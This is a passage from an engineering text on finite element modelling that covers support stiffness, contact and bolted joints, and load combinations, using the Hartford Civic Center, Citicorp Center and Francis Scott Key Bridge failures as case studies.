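The deflections are a fair measure of the supports' effect, but the peak stresses are not, because they occur, according to Wilke, at the edge of the fixed region near a screw hole, where the model has a stress singularity. Steel that stretches in one direction shrinks in the others. A fixed surface prevents this shrinkage while the free surface beside it allows it, and in elastic theory the abrupt change produces an infinite stress along the edge. When the agents repeated the nominal case on a coarser mesh, the peak fell by 29% to 1,166 MPa, while the deflection changed by less than 3%. A real screw would give slightly and the steel around it would yield, so none of these peaks would occur in the actual bracket.

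The critical stress is at the bend. A hand calculation gives 480 MPa there, which is 2.4 times the 200 MPa yield strength that the agents assumed. Wilke reports that the finite element stress averaged over that section agrees with the hand calculation. As with the pump bracket, this stress doesn't depend on the stiffness of the wall. The deflection also exceeds the agents' limit of 2.5 mm in all three versions. Although the supports had a large effect on the numbers, the bracket fails whichever support is right.

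The agents still made a mistake about the supports that would have mattered if the margin had been smaller. The agent that specified the supports labelled the stiff version as conservative for strength because it expected stiff supports to concentrate stress at the bend. That version actually gave the lowest peak stress of the three, so a reader who trusted the label would have checked strength with the most favourable model. Wilke's own paper explains that under a fixed load, flexible supports tend to raise both stress and deflection.

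All three versions also prevent every screw from pulling out of the wall. Wilke acknowledges that they leave out pull-out from plasterboard, an obvious way for a loaded shelf to come down. The pipeline automatically checked the mesh, its convergence, agreement with hand-calculated bounds, and the design code, but none of these four checks compared the supports with a real wall. Wilke leaves that to a professional engineer, who would also have to correct the geometry. Wilke measured the bracket and found that its arm was 150 mm long, not 125 mm as modelled, and its steel was 3 mm thick, not 2.5 mm. By simple beam theory, these two errors cancel exactly in the deflection, so a test of the sag wouldn't have exposed them.

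### The Hartford Civic Center roof

Supports can also be missing inside a structure, where people rarely think of them as boundary conditions. At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 25 m onto the arena floor under heavy snow. The building was empty, but about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there the evening before.

The roof was a *space frame*, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars. It measured 91 by 110 m and rested on four pylons. Snow and the roof's own weight compressed the bars in its top layer, called top chords, so these could buckle. Each was 9.14 m long and consisted of four steel angles joined in a cross, a shape that resists buckling poorly. The designers counted on extra diagonal bars to brace each chord at its midpoint, so that it could only buckle over 4.57 m. By the column formula, halving the length quadruples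 the critical load.

A panel appointed by the city hired the engineering firm Lev Zetlin Associates to investigate. Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, quote its 1978 report. The chords along the edges had no effective brace at their midpoints. The two bars that met each chord there lay in the same plane as the chord, so they could brace it within that plane but not at right angles to it, where it was free to buckle over its full 9.14 m. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, a student's summary, describes the edge bars as free to bow outward.

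The braces were also softer than the rigid ones the designers had assumed. The diagonals joined the structure some distance below the chords, and the flexible connection between the diagonals and the chords acted as what the investigators called a "spring brace". For this and similar reasons, the interior chords were only partially braced.

A reviewer would have had trouble finding this assumption in the computer model. The model's list of supports would have shown four pylons, with no errors. According to the investigators, the model contained only the top and bottom chords and the main diagonals, without the bracing bars, and the roof load was applied only at the main joints. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, an article by the forensic engineer Sean Brady, says that the designers and their software used an unbraced length of 4.57 m. So the restraint probably entered the analysis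 as a length in the buckling check.

The roof had other faults besides missing restraint. The frame weighed 23 lb per square foot, although the designers had estimated 18, and some edge chords had to resist bending they were not designed for. The investigators found chords on the east and west edges overloaded by 852%. Brady attributes the overload to the bracing, while Martin and Delatte list it as a separate design error. The fourfold loss of buckling strength is too small to explain the overload by itself, which suggests that several errors combined. The total load that night was about half what the roof should have been able to carry.

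Other investigators disagreed about which failure came first. Loomis and Loomis, another engineering firm, accepted that gross design errors caused the collapse but concluded that the chords failed by twisting. In a later journal article, Loomis, Loomis and colleagues compared a twisting analysis with the snow load, the sag during construction and the pattern of the wreckage, and called twisting a highly probable cause. If they are right, the missing sideways braces matter less, because the load at which a plain cross-shaped bar twists hardly depends on its length. A consultant for the architect's insurer instead blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard. The designers disputed the Zetlin report. All parties settled out of court, so no judge decided between these accounts.

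Warning signs appeared during construction. Before the contractors fitted the roof deck, they measured a sag twice as large as the computer had predicted. The designers replied that such discrepancies were to be expected. Another contractor then found that the brackets for the edge panels didn't line up with the distorted frame, and cut and welded them until they fitted. The measured sag was good evidence that the real roof differed from the model, although it could not by itself show which assumption was wrong.

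### Checking the supports

Every static analysis reports the *reactions*, the forces and moments that the supports exert on the structure. Comparing their sum with the intended load can reveal a load that somebody entered twice or in the wrong units, but not whether the supports have the right stiffness. The beam between the walls passes this check in every row of its table, because each wall carries 30 kN whatever the value of k.

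A reviewer learns more by checking whether the real support could supply each reaction. For example, a beam modelled with fixed ends might need a moment of 30 kN·m from each wall. If the drawing shows two small bolts through the middle of the beam's end, the support can't provide that moment.

The deformed shape, drawn with the movements exaggerated, shows which motions the supports allow. A beam should be level at a fixed end and sloped at a pinned end. For a member in compression, the reviewer should also ask for the buckled shape, see which way the member moves, and look on the drawings for the part that would prevent that movement. At Hartford, a photograph taken during construction showed two of the top chords already bowed.

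The analyst should next run the model with the softest and the stiffest supports that the site evidence allows, and record every result that a decision depends on, because the worst support stiffness differs between results. Where resonance is possible, the analyst should also run intermediate stiffnesses. If every run leads to the same verdict, as it did for Wilke's bracket, the analyst doesn't need a more precise stiffness.

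If the verdict changes, somebody has to measure the support's rotational stiffness. The direct way is to apply a known moment and record how far the end turns, but a vibration test is often easier. If the beam's mass and EI are known and it rings at 7.5 Hz, the table gives a kL/EI of about 6. If they are not known, the ratio of the second natural frequency to the first helps, because it doesn't depend on the mass, EI or length of a uniform beam. The ratio is 4.0 for pinned ends, 3.0 at kL/EI = 6 and 2.76 for fixed ends.

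*Boundary-condition identification from a scale-invariant frequency ratio* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure in which the engineer measures both frequencies before and after deliberately changing the support, then calculates the stiffness from the change in their ratio. The procedure has not yet been tested experimentally, but a related method has worked in a laboratory. *Physics-guided impact localisation and force estimation in composite plates with uncertainty quantification* (2025) modelled the edges of a composite plate as springs and adjusted their stiffness to match the measured frequencies. Two clamped edges had a normalised stiffness of about 0.69, so even a laboratory clamp was not perfectly rigid.

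A vibration test moves the structure only slightly. A bolted connection that holds firm during the test may slip under the full load, so the measured stiffness can be too high for a strength calculation.

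## Contact and joints between parts

A bolted connection slips when the force along its surfaces exceeds the friction between them, and it opens when a load pulls the parts apart harder than the bolts press them together. The contact definition that the analyst gives each pair of touching surfaces determines whether the model can simulate slipping or opening.

Dry surfaces can push on each other but can't pull. If g is the gap between two surfaces and p is the pressure, then at every point

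g ≥ 0, p ≥ 0, g · p = 0

The last condition means that pressure exists only where the gap has closed. Friction limits the shear stress τ, which acts along the surface:

|τ| ≤ μ p

Here μ is the friction coefficient. Frictional contact applies all of these conditions, and the other common choices simplify them:

| Contact definition | Can the surfaces pull on each other? | Shear the interface can carry |
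|---|---|---|
| Bonded | Yes | Unlimited |
| No separation | Yes | Almost none |
| Frictionless | No | None |
| Rough | No | Unlimited while the surfaces touch |
| Frictional | No | Up to μ times the pressure |

### Two plates in bending

Suppose two identical steel plates lie one on top of the other, each of width b = 100 mm and thickness h = 10 mm. They stick out 500 mm from a rigid clamp, and a load of 1 kN presses down on the tip of the upper one. If the plates slide freely, each bends about its own middle, and their combined resistance to bending is

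I = 2 · b h³/12

Bonding turns them into a single plate of thickness 2h:

I = b (2h)³/12 = 8 · b h³/12

The bonded pair is therefore four times stiffer. The peak stress under a bending moment M is 3M/(bh²) with free sliding and half that, 3M/(2bh²), with bonding. If the load pulls the upper plate upwards instead, frictionless contact lets that plate lift off and carry everything alone:

| Contact definition | Load pressing down | Load pulling up |
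|---|---|---|
| Bonded | 75 MPa, 3.0 mm at the tip | 75 MPa, 3.0 mm |
| Frictionless | 150 MPa, 11.9 mm | 300 MPa, 23.8 mm |

All four results are exact solutions of ordinary beam theory, so a finer mesh would not show which of them is right. It is more useful to work out what the bonded interface has to carry. Under the downward load, the upper plate of the bonded pair is in tension, averaging 37.5 MPa over its cross-section at the clamp. This amounts to 37.5 kN, all of which has to pass through the interface as shear. Weld or glue might carry that force, but plates that merely lie on each other would slide.

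### A preloaded bolt

Tightening a bolt stretches it and squeezes the parts under its head. The resulting force is the *preload*, F₀. When an external load P tries to pull the parts apart, the bolt stretches slightly more and the parts spring back by the same amount, so they share the load in proportion to their stiffnesses. The bolt's share is the *joint factor*:

φ = k_b / (k_b + k_j)

where k_b is the stiffness of the bolt and k_j that of the clamped parts. While the joint stays closed,

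F_bolt = F₀ + φP

F_clamp = F₀ − (1 − φ)P

The joint opens when F_clamp reaches zero, and from then on the bolt carries the whole of P. Here is a bolt with a joint factor of 0.2 under a load that cycles between 0 and 10 kN:

| Preload (kN) | Load that opens the joint (kN) | Bolt force (kN) | Range (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 20 to 22 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 to 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 to 10 | 6 |
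| 0 | 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 |

*Fatigue*, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, depends mainly on the range of the stress. A common rule for steel is that the number of cycles to failure falls with the cube of the range. By that rule, a bolt that has lost its preload lasts 1/125 as long, because its stress range is five times larger. The tight bolt's higher average force shortens its life somewhat, but by far less. Comparing only the highest forces would wrongly suggest that the loose bolt lasts longer, because it peaks at 10 kN and the tight one at 22 kN.

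The range doesn't change between 20 and 8 kN of preload, so varying a 20 kN preload by a few per cent would show no effect. Below 8 kN, every kilonewton of lost preload adds a kilonewton to the range.

### Why models start out bonded

An assembly may have hundreds of interfaces, and few analysts define them all by hand. Ansys creates a contact automatically wherever the gap between two bodies is smaller than a set tolerance, and makes it bonded by default. Altair's *Contact Conditions* also lists bonded as the default, except around the shanks of bolts. Bonded contact is also quick to solve because the contact area doesn't change with the load, so the problem stays linear, according to Ansys' *Specify Contact Definitions*. Ansys' *Definition Settings* adds that the types that allow gaps usually take longer and may not converge.

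Bonding every interface is a reasonable way to get a first run and confirm that the model holds together, but a beginner may see no reason to change the contacts afterwards. In the Ansys forum thread *gaps in self made car jack*, kubatycjan wanted the jack to stay still under a two-tonne load and asked why the model needed movable joints. An Ansys employee replied that bonded contact amounts to a weld, which the real jack didn't have, and would give incorrect results.

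The most dangerous of those results is tension that the real joint can't carry. For example, if the model bonds the pump bracket's back plate to the wall, the upper bolt may appear almost unloaded.

A bonded model can still be useful when its interface carries tension, however. If the preloaded joint above were modelled as bonded, with no preload, the 10 kN load would put 2 kN into the bolt and 8 kN of tension across the interface. In the real joint, the clamping force falls by the same 8 kN, from 20 to 12 kN, so the bonded model gives the right force range for the bolt, provided the bonded area is about as stiff as the real contact. This no longer holds once the joint opens. At a load of 30 kN, the model would add only 6 kN to the bolt force, while the real bolt force would rise by 10 kN, from 20 to 30 kN.

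A reviewer should ask for a plot of the normal stress across each interface and compare any tension with the preload pressure at the same point, because a bolt clamps hardest near its head. Where the tension is larger, or where there is no preload, the analyst should change that interface to a contact type that can separate and rerun the model. A gap plot from the new run shows where the joint opens.

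The contact status plot marks surfaces as bonded, sticking, sliding or open. In a bonded model it shows bonding wherever the program has made a bond, so it can reveal a missing or unintended connection, but not false tension. Ansys' *Verification of Bond Status* describes a version for a program in which bonds can break during the run. This version counts the bonded nodes on each element, so a failed bond shows up as a lower count. Some bonds have no contact element from which to plot a status. In Autodesk's *Types of Contact*, bonded parts share a node where they meet, and the reviewer has to look for tension in the ordinary stress plot.

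### A blind prediction of a bolted panel

Preload also affects vibration, because it controls the stiffness of a joint and the energy lost to friction (*Full-field laser-Doppler-vibrometry FRF dataset for a four-bolt aluminum plate under bolt-torque variation*, 2026). In *The Tribomechadynamics Research Challenge*, Krack, Brake and colleagues (2025) describe a blind test of how well specialists can predict those effects. Eight research groups modelled a steel panel 1.5 mm thick, with six M6 bolts clamping each end. They had the drawings, the assembly instructions and the tightening torque, but no test data. The organisers asked them to predict the panel's lowest natural frequency and its *damping ratio*, a measure of how quickly vibration dies away, at amplitudes from almost zero to at least twice the panel's thickness.

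For very small vibrations, the predicted frequencies were good. Apart from two outliers, they lay within ±4% of one another and were mostly slightly above the measurements. Both outliers came from models with unusual contact assumptions. The model with the low prediction held the panel only at its bolt holes, and the one with the high prediction never let the touching surfaces move apart, although Krack and colleagues also attribute the outliers to other choices.

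The predictions were much worse for larger vibrations. The real panel's frequency first fell and then rose as the movement grew. Some groups predicted hardly any fall, others predicted a fall of about 17%, and one predicted only a rise. The predicted damping ratios differed so much that the organisers needed a logarithmic scale to fit most of them on one graph. These differences matter for strength because halving the damping roughly doubles the movement at resonance. The group that matched the measured damping best had added a constant 0.3% from experience, so its success is little evidence that its friction model was accurate.

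Krack and colleagues attribute much of the error to contact that was too stiff. This is plausible, since stiff joints force the panel to stretch as it bends. But three groups left this stretching out of their models, and the groups also used different meshes and solution methods, so the spread doesn't measure the effect of contact alone.

The inputs varied widely too. From the same torque of 10.1 N·m, the groups inferred preloads between 6.1 and 16.3 kN per bolt, though most chose about 10 kN. Pressure-sensitive film in one joint showed 12 to 19 MPa over 34.1 cm², or roughly 7 to 11 kN per bolt, so the highest estimate was probably much too high. In the fatigue example above, a preload of 16.3 kN would keep the bolt's force range at 2 kN, while 6.1 kN would let the joint open and raise the range to 3.9 kN.

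The test results also varied, but less. Bhattu, Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental analysis of the TRC benchmark system*, report that taking the panel out and bolting it back in changed the frequency by less than 2%. Turning it over raised the average from 101 to 107 Hz. Rolling had left the panel with a curve of about 1.2 mm, three times the tolerance on the drawing. Every group had assumed that the panel was flat, so their near agreement on the frequency did not reveal the error.

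### How far friction coefficients scatter

The groups in the challenge chose friction coefficients from 0.15 to 0.67, although they all knew the materials, surface finish and temperature. Laboratory measurements narrow this range less than one might hope. *Guidelines to use input contact parameters for nonlinear dynamic analysis* (Fantetti, Botto and colleagues, 2024) compares the test rigs of Imperial College London and the Politecnico di Torino. In each test, a rig rubbed a pair of small specimens from one batch of stainless steel together for two and a half hours, and the two laboratories used more than 100 pairs in all.

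In a typical test the friction coefficient started near 0.1 and rose quickly as rubbing removed oxide and dirt. It then settled at averages between 0.72 and 1.04, depending on the rig and the load. Repeat tests under the same conditions agreed to within 4% at Imperial and 8% in Turin, so most of the uncertainty about a real joint comes from not knowing how worn and clean its surfaces are. The settled values may not apply to a tight joint. Krack and colleagues question whether coefficients from fully sliding surfaces hold where only part of the interface slips.

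For the stacked plates to pass 37.5 kN of shear by friction alone, bolts along the plates would have to clamp them with a total of 52 kN if the coefficient of friction is 0.72, or 375 kN if it is 0.1. A designer who relies on friction to prevent sliding should therefore assume a low coefficient. For a joint that is meant to slide, such as one that lets a pipe expand, a high coefficient is the safe assumption, because friction in the joint loads the neighbouring parts.

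### Solver settings that act like physical stiffness

Many programs enforce contact by the *penalty method*. They let the surfaces overlap slightly and push them apart with a pressure proportional to the overlap:

p = k_n × overlap

In bonded contact, the same imaginary springs also pull. In its bolted bracket example, COMSOL uses this spring method for the bolt-tightening step because it is fast and robust, then switches to a more accurate method for the service load.

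If the mathematical model allows no overlap, the springs cause a numerical error that shrinks as k_n rises. But real surfaces touch only at their high points, which deform, so a finite stiffness can also be a physical assumption. Fantetti and colleagues used the Imperial measurements to fit a stiffness for sideways movement that grows with the square root of the pressure. At the roughly 15 MPa in the challenge panel's joints, their formula gives about 24,000 N/mm³. Some groups in the challenge used values from 8,000 to 100,000 N/mm³, and others made the contact perfectly rigid. The fit is a rough guide at best, because the panel was made of different steels and the stiffness measurements had an uncertainty of 25% at Imperial and 60% in Turin.

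A default can change this stiffness without the analyst noticing. PADT's *Default Contact Stiffness Behavior for Bonded Contact* (2014), a blog post from an Ansys reseller, describes a model with two unconnected assemblies, a ring on two blocks and a disk on a column. With every contact bonded, the peak stress in the ring was about 41,000 (the post gives no units). Changing the contact under the disk from bonded to rough lowered the ring's peak stress to 15,277, although no load could pass between the disk and the ring. The program's default stiffness factor was 10 when all contacts were bonded, but 1 for every contact if any of them was not. Current versions may behave differently.

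PADT recommends setting the factor by hand, which makes the result repeatable but doesn't show that it is right. The analyst should also raise the stiffness in steps until the result settles, as in mesh refinement. The ring's stress changed by a factor of 2.7 between the two settings, so neither result was shown to have settled. The preloaded bolt is also sensitive to contact stiffness. If the penalty springs are only as stiff as the clamped parts, they halve k_j, the joint factor rises from 0.2 to 0.33, and the bolt's load range grows from 2 to 3.3 kN. By the cube rule, its predicted life falls by a factor of more than four.

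Contact tolerances can determine whether the model has a joint. Suppose the designer leaves a 3.6 mm expansion gap at the end of the heated 6 m bar. If the detection tolerance is larger than the gap, the program bonds across it, and the thermal stress of up to 126 MPa returns. The offset setting described in PTC's *Contact Behavior in Creo Ansys Simulation* can also close a gap by moving one surface towards the other, and the program then adds the stresses this movement causes.

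The reported contact status can also depend on a tolerance. Ansys' *Why does Contact Tool Initial Information sometimes report a different bonded contact* explains that the check before a run assumed small deflections, so its tolerances could differ from those of a large-deflection run. Ansys addressed this inconsistency in its 2022 R1 release, but a reviewer should still ask for the contact status from the solved model.

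## Load cases and combinations: building the list and finding what is missing

The pump bracket's first model left out the hot pipe, so an analyst needs a way to collect load cases from outside the model. It takes four steps:

1. List every configuration the object passes through in its life: making, lifting, transport, partial completion, use, maintenance and accident.
2. List everything that acts on it in each configuration.
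3. Combine the loads that can act at the same time, using the factors in the governing code.
4. Run every combination and keep the worst result at each place.

For the bracket, the first two steps might give this:

| Configuration | What is different | Loads to add |
|---|---|---|
| Making | The workshop welds the arm to the back plate | Stress that stays in the steel as the weld cools |
| Lifting and transport | The pump may already be on the bracket | Jolts, braking, pull from slings |
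| Partly installed | The pipe is connected but has no hangers yet | The full weight of the pipe |
| Use | The pump runs and the pipes are hot | Pipe force, vibration, starting torque |
| Maintenance | Someone climbs on the pump or hoists it off | A person's weight, an upward pull |
| Accident | A trolley hits the pump, or there is an earthquake | A sideways blow |

The arm is 60 mm deep but only 8 mm thick, so it is 7.5 times weaker against a sideways push than against a downward one. Combined with the pump's weight, a sideways push of about 240 N on the pump brings the steel to yield, and a person leaning on the pump can push that hard. If the workshop ships the bracket with the pump attached, a truck braking at 0.2 g would also bring the steel to yield, provided the arm lies across the direction of travel. A 100 kg worker standing on the pump is less serious, raising the stress from 98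 to 180 MPa and reducing the margin to 0.39. A hoist that pulls upwards before the last pump bolt is out may reverse the load, and the lower wall bolt then has to resist the tension.

Lifting can also reverse the load on a much larger object. A beam of length L and weight w per metre, resting on its ends, has a bending moment of wL²/8 at midspan, which stretches its underside. If a crane lifts the beam by its middle, the moment there is the same size but stretches the top. A steel I-beam is equally strong when bent in either direction, but a concrete beam with reinforcement only along the bottom would crack through, even though it has the strength required for its service load.

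### Factors, and loads that help

Wind, snow and a crowd could in principle all reach their maximum on the same day, but this is so unlikely that designing for it would waste material. Codes therefore combine one variable load at a rare, high value with the others at more ordinary values. In the current edition of ASCE 7, the loading standard of the American Society of Civil Engineers, the main combinations for strength are as follows, leaving out roof loads, snow and earthquakes:

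- 1.4D
- 1.2D + 1.6L
- 1.2D + 1.0L + 1.0W
- 0.9D + 1.0W

D is the *dead load*, the permanent weight of the structure and everything fixed to it. L is the *live load*, such as people and furniture, and W is the wind. The factor on D is small because engineers can usually estimate weight fairly well. However, the frame of the Hartford roof weighed 28% more than its designers had assumed, which a factor of 1.2 would not have covered. The live load gets 1.6 when it is the main variable load and 1.0 when it accompanies an extreme wind. The wind factor is 1.0 because the standard's maps already show a wind that an ordinary building would meet only about once in 700 years. Before 2010 the maps showed a more common wind, and the factor was 1.6.

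The last combination covers places where weight helps. A load is *unfavourable* if it adds to the effect being checked and *favourable* if it reduces it. The building may be lighter than the drawings suggest, so the code multiplies favourable weight by 0.9. The live load is left out because the building may be empty when the storm comes.

Suppose a column carries a dead load of 100 kN and no live load, and the wind can either press down on it or lift it with 110 kN:

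| Combination | Wind pressing down | Wind lifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4D | 140 kN compression (no wind) | 140 kN compression (no wind) |
| 1.2D + 1.0W | 230 kN compression | 10 kN compression |
| 0.9D + 1.0W | 200 kN compression | 20 kN tension |

An analyst who checks only 1.2D + W designs the column for 230 kN of compression. Reversing the wind but keeping the factor of 1.2 on D still gives 10 kN of compression. The analyst finds the 20 kN upward pull on the base only by checking 0.9D − W.

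Without that combination, nobody has a reason to design an anchor. Nothing then holds the column down, so its capacity in tension is zero and its margin is −1, the lowest value a margin can take. Stronger steel or a thicker column would raise the margin in compression but not in uplift, so a general reserve of strength can't make up for a failure mode that the design left out.

The tension is also much more sensitive to the wind than the compression is. A 10% increase in wind force raises the compression from 230 to 241 kN (5%) and the tension from 20 to 31 kN (55%).

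The Eurocodes, the European design standards, reach a similar result with different factors. In the version now in general use, which a revised edition is due to replace, the factor on permanent load is 1.35 where the load is unfavourable and 1.0 where it is favourable. For checks on whether the whole structure lifts or tips over, these become 1.1 and 0.9. The factor on the main variable load is 1.5, but it applies to a more common wind, with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. If this wind lifts the column with 73 kN, the factored value is again 110 kN, and the net uplift is 10 kN with the strength factors and 20 kN with the overturning factors. Individual countries can change these factors.

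The factors and the load values have to come from the same code. An analyst who applied the American factor of 1.0 to the European wind load of 73 kN would get 90 − 73 = 17 kN of compression and again conclude that no anchor was needed. Nothing in the input file would look odd, because each number is correct in its own code.

### The worst result at each place

Different parts of a structure usually have different governing cases. Take a continuous beam over three supports, with two spans of 6 m and a live load of 10 kN per metre that can cover both spans or only one:

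| | Both spans loaded | One span loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Moment over the middle support | 45 kN·m | 22.5 kN·m |
| Largest moment within a span | 25.3 kN·m | 34.5 kN·m |
| Reaction at the far end | 22.5 kN upwards | 3.8 kN downwards |

Loading the whole of a two-span beam is the worst case for the middle support. When only one span is loaded, the moment within that span is 36% higher than when both are, and the far end of the empty span lifts unless the beam's own weight holds it down. The analyst therefore keeps a separate maximum and minimum for every point, together called an *envelope*.

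An envelope can lead to two errors. The first is checking a member for maxima that don't occur together, such as a column's largest compression from one combination and its largest bending moment from another. To avoid this, each combination should keep its own set of forces. The second is adding results from separate load cases in a nonlinear model. If a joint opens, as the preloaded bolt's did, or a contact slips, the result for two loads together is not the sum of the results for each, so the program has to run the whole combination at once.

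Most structural programs can generate the design code's load combinations, which saves a lot of arithmetic and avoids the mistakes that come with it. But the program combines only the load cases the user has entered. If the file contains wind from only two directions, the combinations will leave out every other direction.

### Citicorp Center and the wind from the corner

The load cases for Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in 1977, left out a wind direction. A church stood on one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, put the tower on four tall legs at the middle of its sides instead of at its corners. Large diagonal braces, arranged in chevrons behind the façade, carried the wind load to the legs.

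*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a magazine article based on interviews with LeMessurier and others, is the account most engineers know. New York's building code required a check only for winds blowing straight at a face, and the braces passed it. In June 1978, after a student asked about the legs, LeMessurier calculated that a *quartering wind*, one that strikes a corner, would increase the force in half of the braces by 40%. This figure follows if the wind's force splits into two components of 71% each, one for each pair of faces, and both components load the same brace fully.

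The braces themselves could take 40% more. Their joints were another matter, because the steel contractor had replaced the welds in LeMessurier's design with bolts, and his New York office had sized the bolts for face winds only. By Morgenstern's account, the force on the bolts rose by 160%. The two percentages fit together if gravity was pressing each joint closed with three quarters of the force with which a face wind pulled it open:

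- face wind: 100 − 75 = 25
- quartering wind: 140 − 75 = 65

The second result is 2.6 times the first, the same effect as in the earlier column example but on a larger scale. A safety factor applied to the net force of 25 would have to be 2.6 to cover the change. Applying the factors before the subtraction works far better. With the older wind factor of 1.6 and a factor of 0.9 on the weight, the face wind gives 160 − 67.5 = 92.5, which is more than the quartering wind's 65.

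LeMessurier's office had left out a safety margin of this kind. Morgenstern reports that the steel specification included one for joints in columns, but the team had classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt. After studying the wind-tunnel results, LeMessurier put the chance of a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint, on the thirtieth floor, at one in 16 in any year. A 410-ton sliding block near the top, which damped the tower's swaying, would cut the chance to one in 55, but only while the block had electricity. Welders fixed steel plates over the joints at night while the building stayed in use. According to ASCE's *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp tower* (2025), a review of a recent book on the case, they finished by the end of 1978. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, another review of the book, puts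 as much blame on the separation between designers and builders, which let the change to bolts go through without LeMessurier's knowledge.

Forty years later, engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recalculated the wind's effect and got the opposite answer. Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section*, modelled a tower of the same type, 238 m tall. The original wind-tunnel data were not public, so they used tests of a similar square tower at Tokyo Polytechnic University, where 500 sensors had measured the pressure 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. They computed the forces in the structure at every one of those moments, for the combination 1.2D + 1.0L + 1.0W:

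| | Face wind | Corner wind |
|---|---|---|
| Peak overturning moment along the wind (GN·m) | 5.35 | 4.31 |
| Peak overturning moment across the wind (GN·m) | 6.01 | 2.90 |
| Largest force in a leg (MN) | 104 | 74 |
| Demand divided by capacity, lowest braces | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Face winds were worse everywhere except in the corner columns, which carry no wind load. This is mainly because wind hitting a flat face sheds swirls of air alternately from the two sides, and these rock the tower across the wind harder than the wind pushes along it. NIST's *Blown Away*, an article by Dat Duthinh, one of the engineers, concludes that a tower safely designed for face winds would also have been safe for quartering winds, whether bolted or welded.

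Park and colleagues lacked complete drawings and modelled an isolated tower in open country. Duthinh later obtained the original results from wind-tunnel tests that included the buildings within 610 m, and these also showed larger overturning moments for face winds than for corner winds. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp Building design wind loads*, he traces the alarm to the way LeMessurier combined loads. LeMessurier appears to have treated a corner wind as two steady face winds whose peak effects occur together. These effects actually fluctuate, and their peaks seldom coincide. Computers of the time could not calculate how the force in each brace varied over time, so some such shortcut was hard to avoid.

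The quartering wind was therefore probably less dangerous than LeMessurier believed, but this does not show that the bolts were adequate. The NIST conclusion assumes the tower was safe in face winds, but by Morgenstern's account the team had left a safety margin out of the bolt design for every wind direction. The published calculation also uses the full dead load. This works for comparing wind directions, since gravity is the same in both, but the calculation gives no figure for the tension in the joints, where a smaller dead load would govern. Duthinh himself calls the doubled brace forces the major reason for the repair, but not the only one. According to Morgenstern, the wind-tunnel specialists LeMessurier consulted in 1978 told him that 40% could be too low for a real storm. The later work contradicts their judgment without explaining how they reached it.

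The load case belonged on the list whichever side is right. ASCE 7 now includes a case for wind on two adjacent faces at once, and Duthinh cites its rule that each load is taken at 75%. For a brace loaded equally by both, the total is 1.5 times the force from one face. A designer using the standard's simplified method today would therefore have to check a 50% increase, more than the 40% that worried LeMessurier. A wind-tunnel study might then show that face winds govern after all, but the designer has to run the case to find out.

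### The Francis Scott Key Bridge and the growth of ships

A load list that is complete when a structure opens can also go out of date. When the Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in Baltimore in 1977, the largest container ships were about 213 m long. The *Dali*, which struck it on 26 March 2024, was 300 m long and displaced more than 112,000 tonnes. A loose signal wire had cut the ship's electrical power, disabling its propulsion and steering. The ship hit one of the two piers beside the navigation channel, and the main spans fell, killing six road workers.

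The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then made a calculation that the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never made. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) uses a method from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) for the *annual frequency of collapse*, the chance in any year that a ship brings the bridge down. For each type of ship and each pier, the engineer multiplies five quantities:

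AF = N × P_off × P_hit × P_collapse × F

N is the number of passages a year. P_off is the chance that a ship leaves its course, P_hit the chance that it then hits the pier, and P_collapse the chance that the bridge falls as a result. F allows for protection such as artificial islands or *dolphins*, free-standing structures in the water that stop a ship before it reaches the pier. Adding up the products gave the following:

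| Pier | Annual frequency of collapse |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.000048 |
| 17 (struck by the *Dali*) | 0.001430 |
| 18 | 0.001442 |
| 19 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.002921 |

AASHTO's limit for a bridge on an important route is 0.0001, and the estimate for the Key Bridge was 29 times that. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the bridge would still have failed the check. Its dolphins were too small and in the wrong places to protect the two main piers fully.

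A chance of one in 342 a year is less than one in a million for each of the 3,775 ship passages recorded in 2023, but over 50 years at the same traffic it adds up to about 14%, compared with the 0.5% the limit would allow. Traffic was also growing. Cargo through Baltimore rose by 72% between 2013 and 2023, and the widened Panama Canal had admitted larger ships since 2016.

The owner had broken no rule. AASHTO published its method for checking bridges against ship collisions in 1991, after a ship brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980. New bridges on the national network have to pass the check, but AASHTO only recommends it for older ones, and the Federal Highway Administration cannot require it. The agency can require an assessment of how much traffic load a bridge can carry, but even a flawless one does not cover ship collisions.

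The NTSB found that, in March 2006, members of Baltimore's harbour safety committee discussed the danger of a ship striking a bridge. A state transport official said the 1991 guidelines did not apply to the area's bridges because all of them were older, and the owner's representative said the Key Bridge was not designed to withstand a large ship. Pier protection stayed in the committee's minutes for years, but the discussions led to no action.

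The NTSB attributes the collision to the *Dali*'s loss of power. It lists the bridge's missing protection as a contributing cause of the collapse, reasoning that an assessment could have led the owner to add some. That inference is less certain than the calculation itself, since an owner who knows of a risk may still not find the money to reduce it. The owner maintains, as CBS News reported, that the collapse was the sole fault of the *Dali*. But a bridge designer cannot control the wiring of passing ships and has to treat a drifting ship as a load. Most reported bridge strikes between 2002 and 2023 had causes other than a loss of power, propulsion or steering.

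In March 2025 the NTSB named 30 owners of 68 older bridges that large ships pass under and that nobody had assessed for current traffic. By November, 13 owners or agencies had finished the calculation. Eight found all their bridges within the limit, and five found at least one above it. The five included the Maryland Transportation Authority, whose Chesapeake Bay Bridge exceeded the limit on both spans.

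### Stages that last only a few weeks

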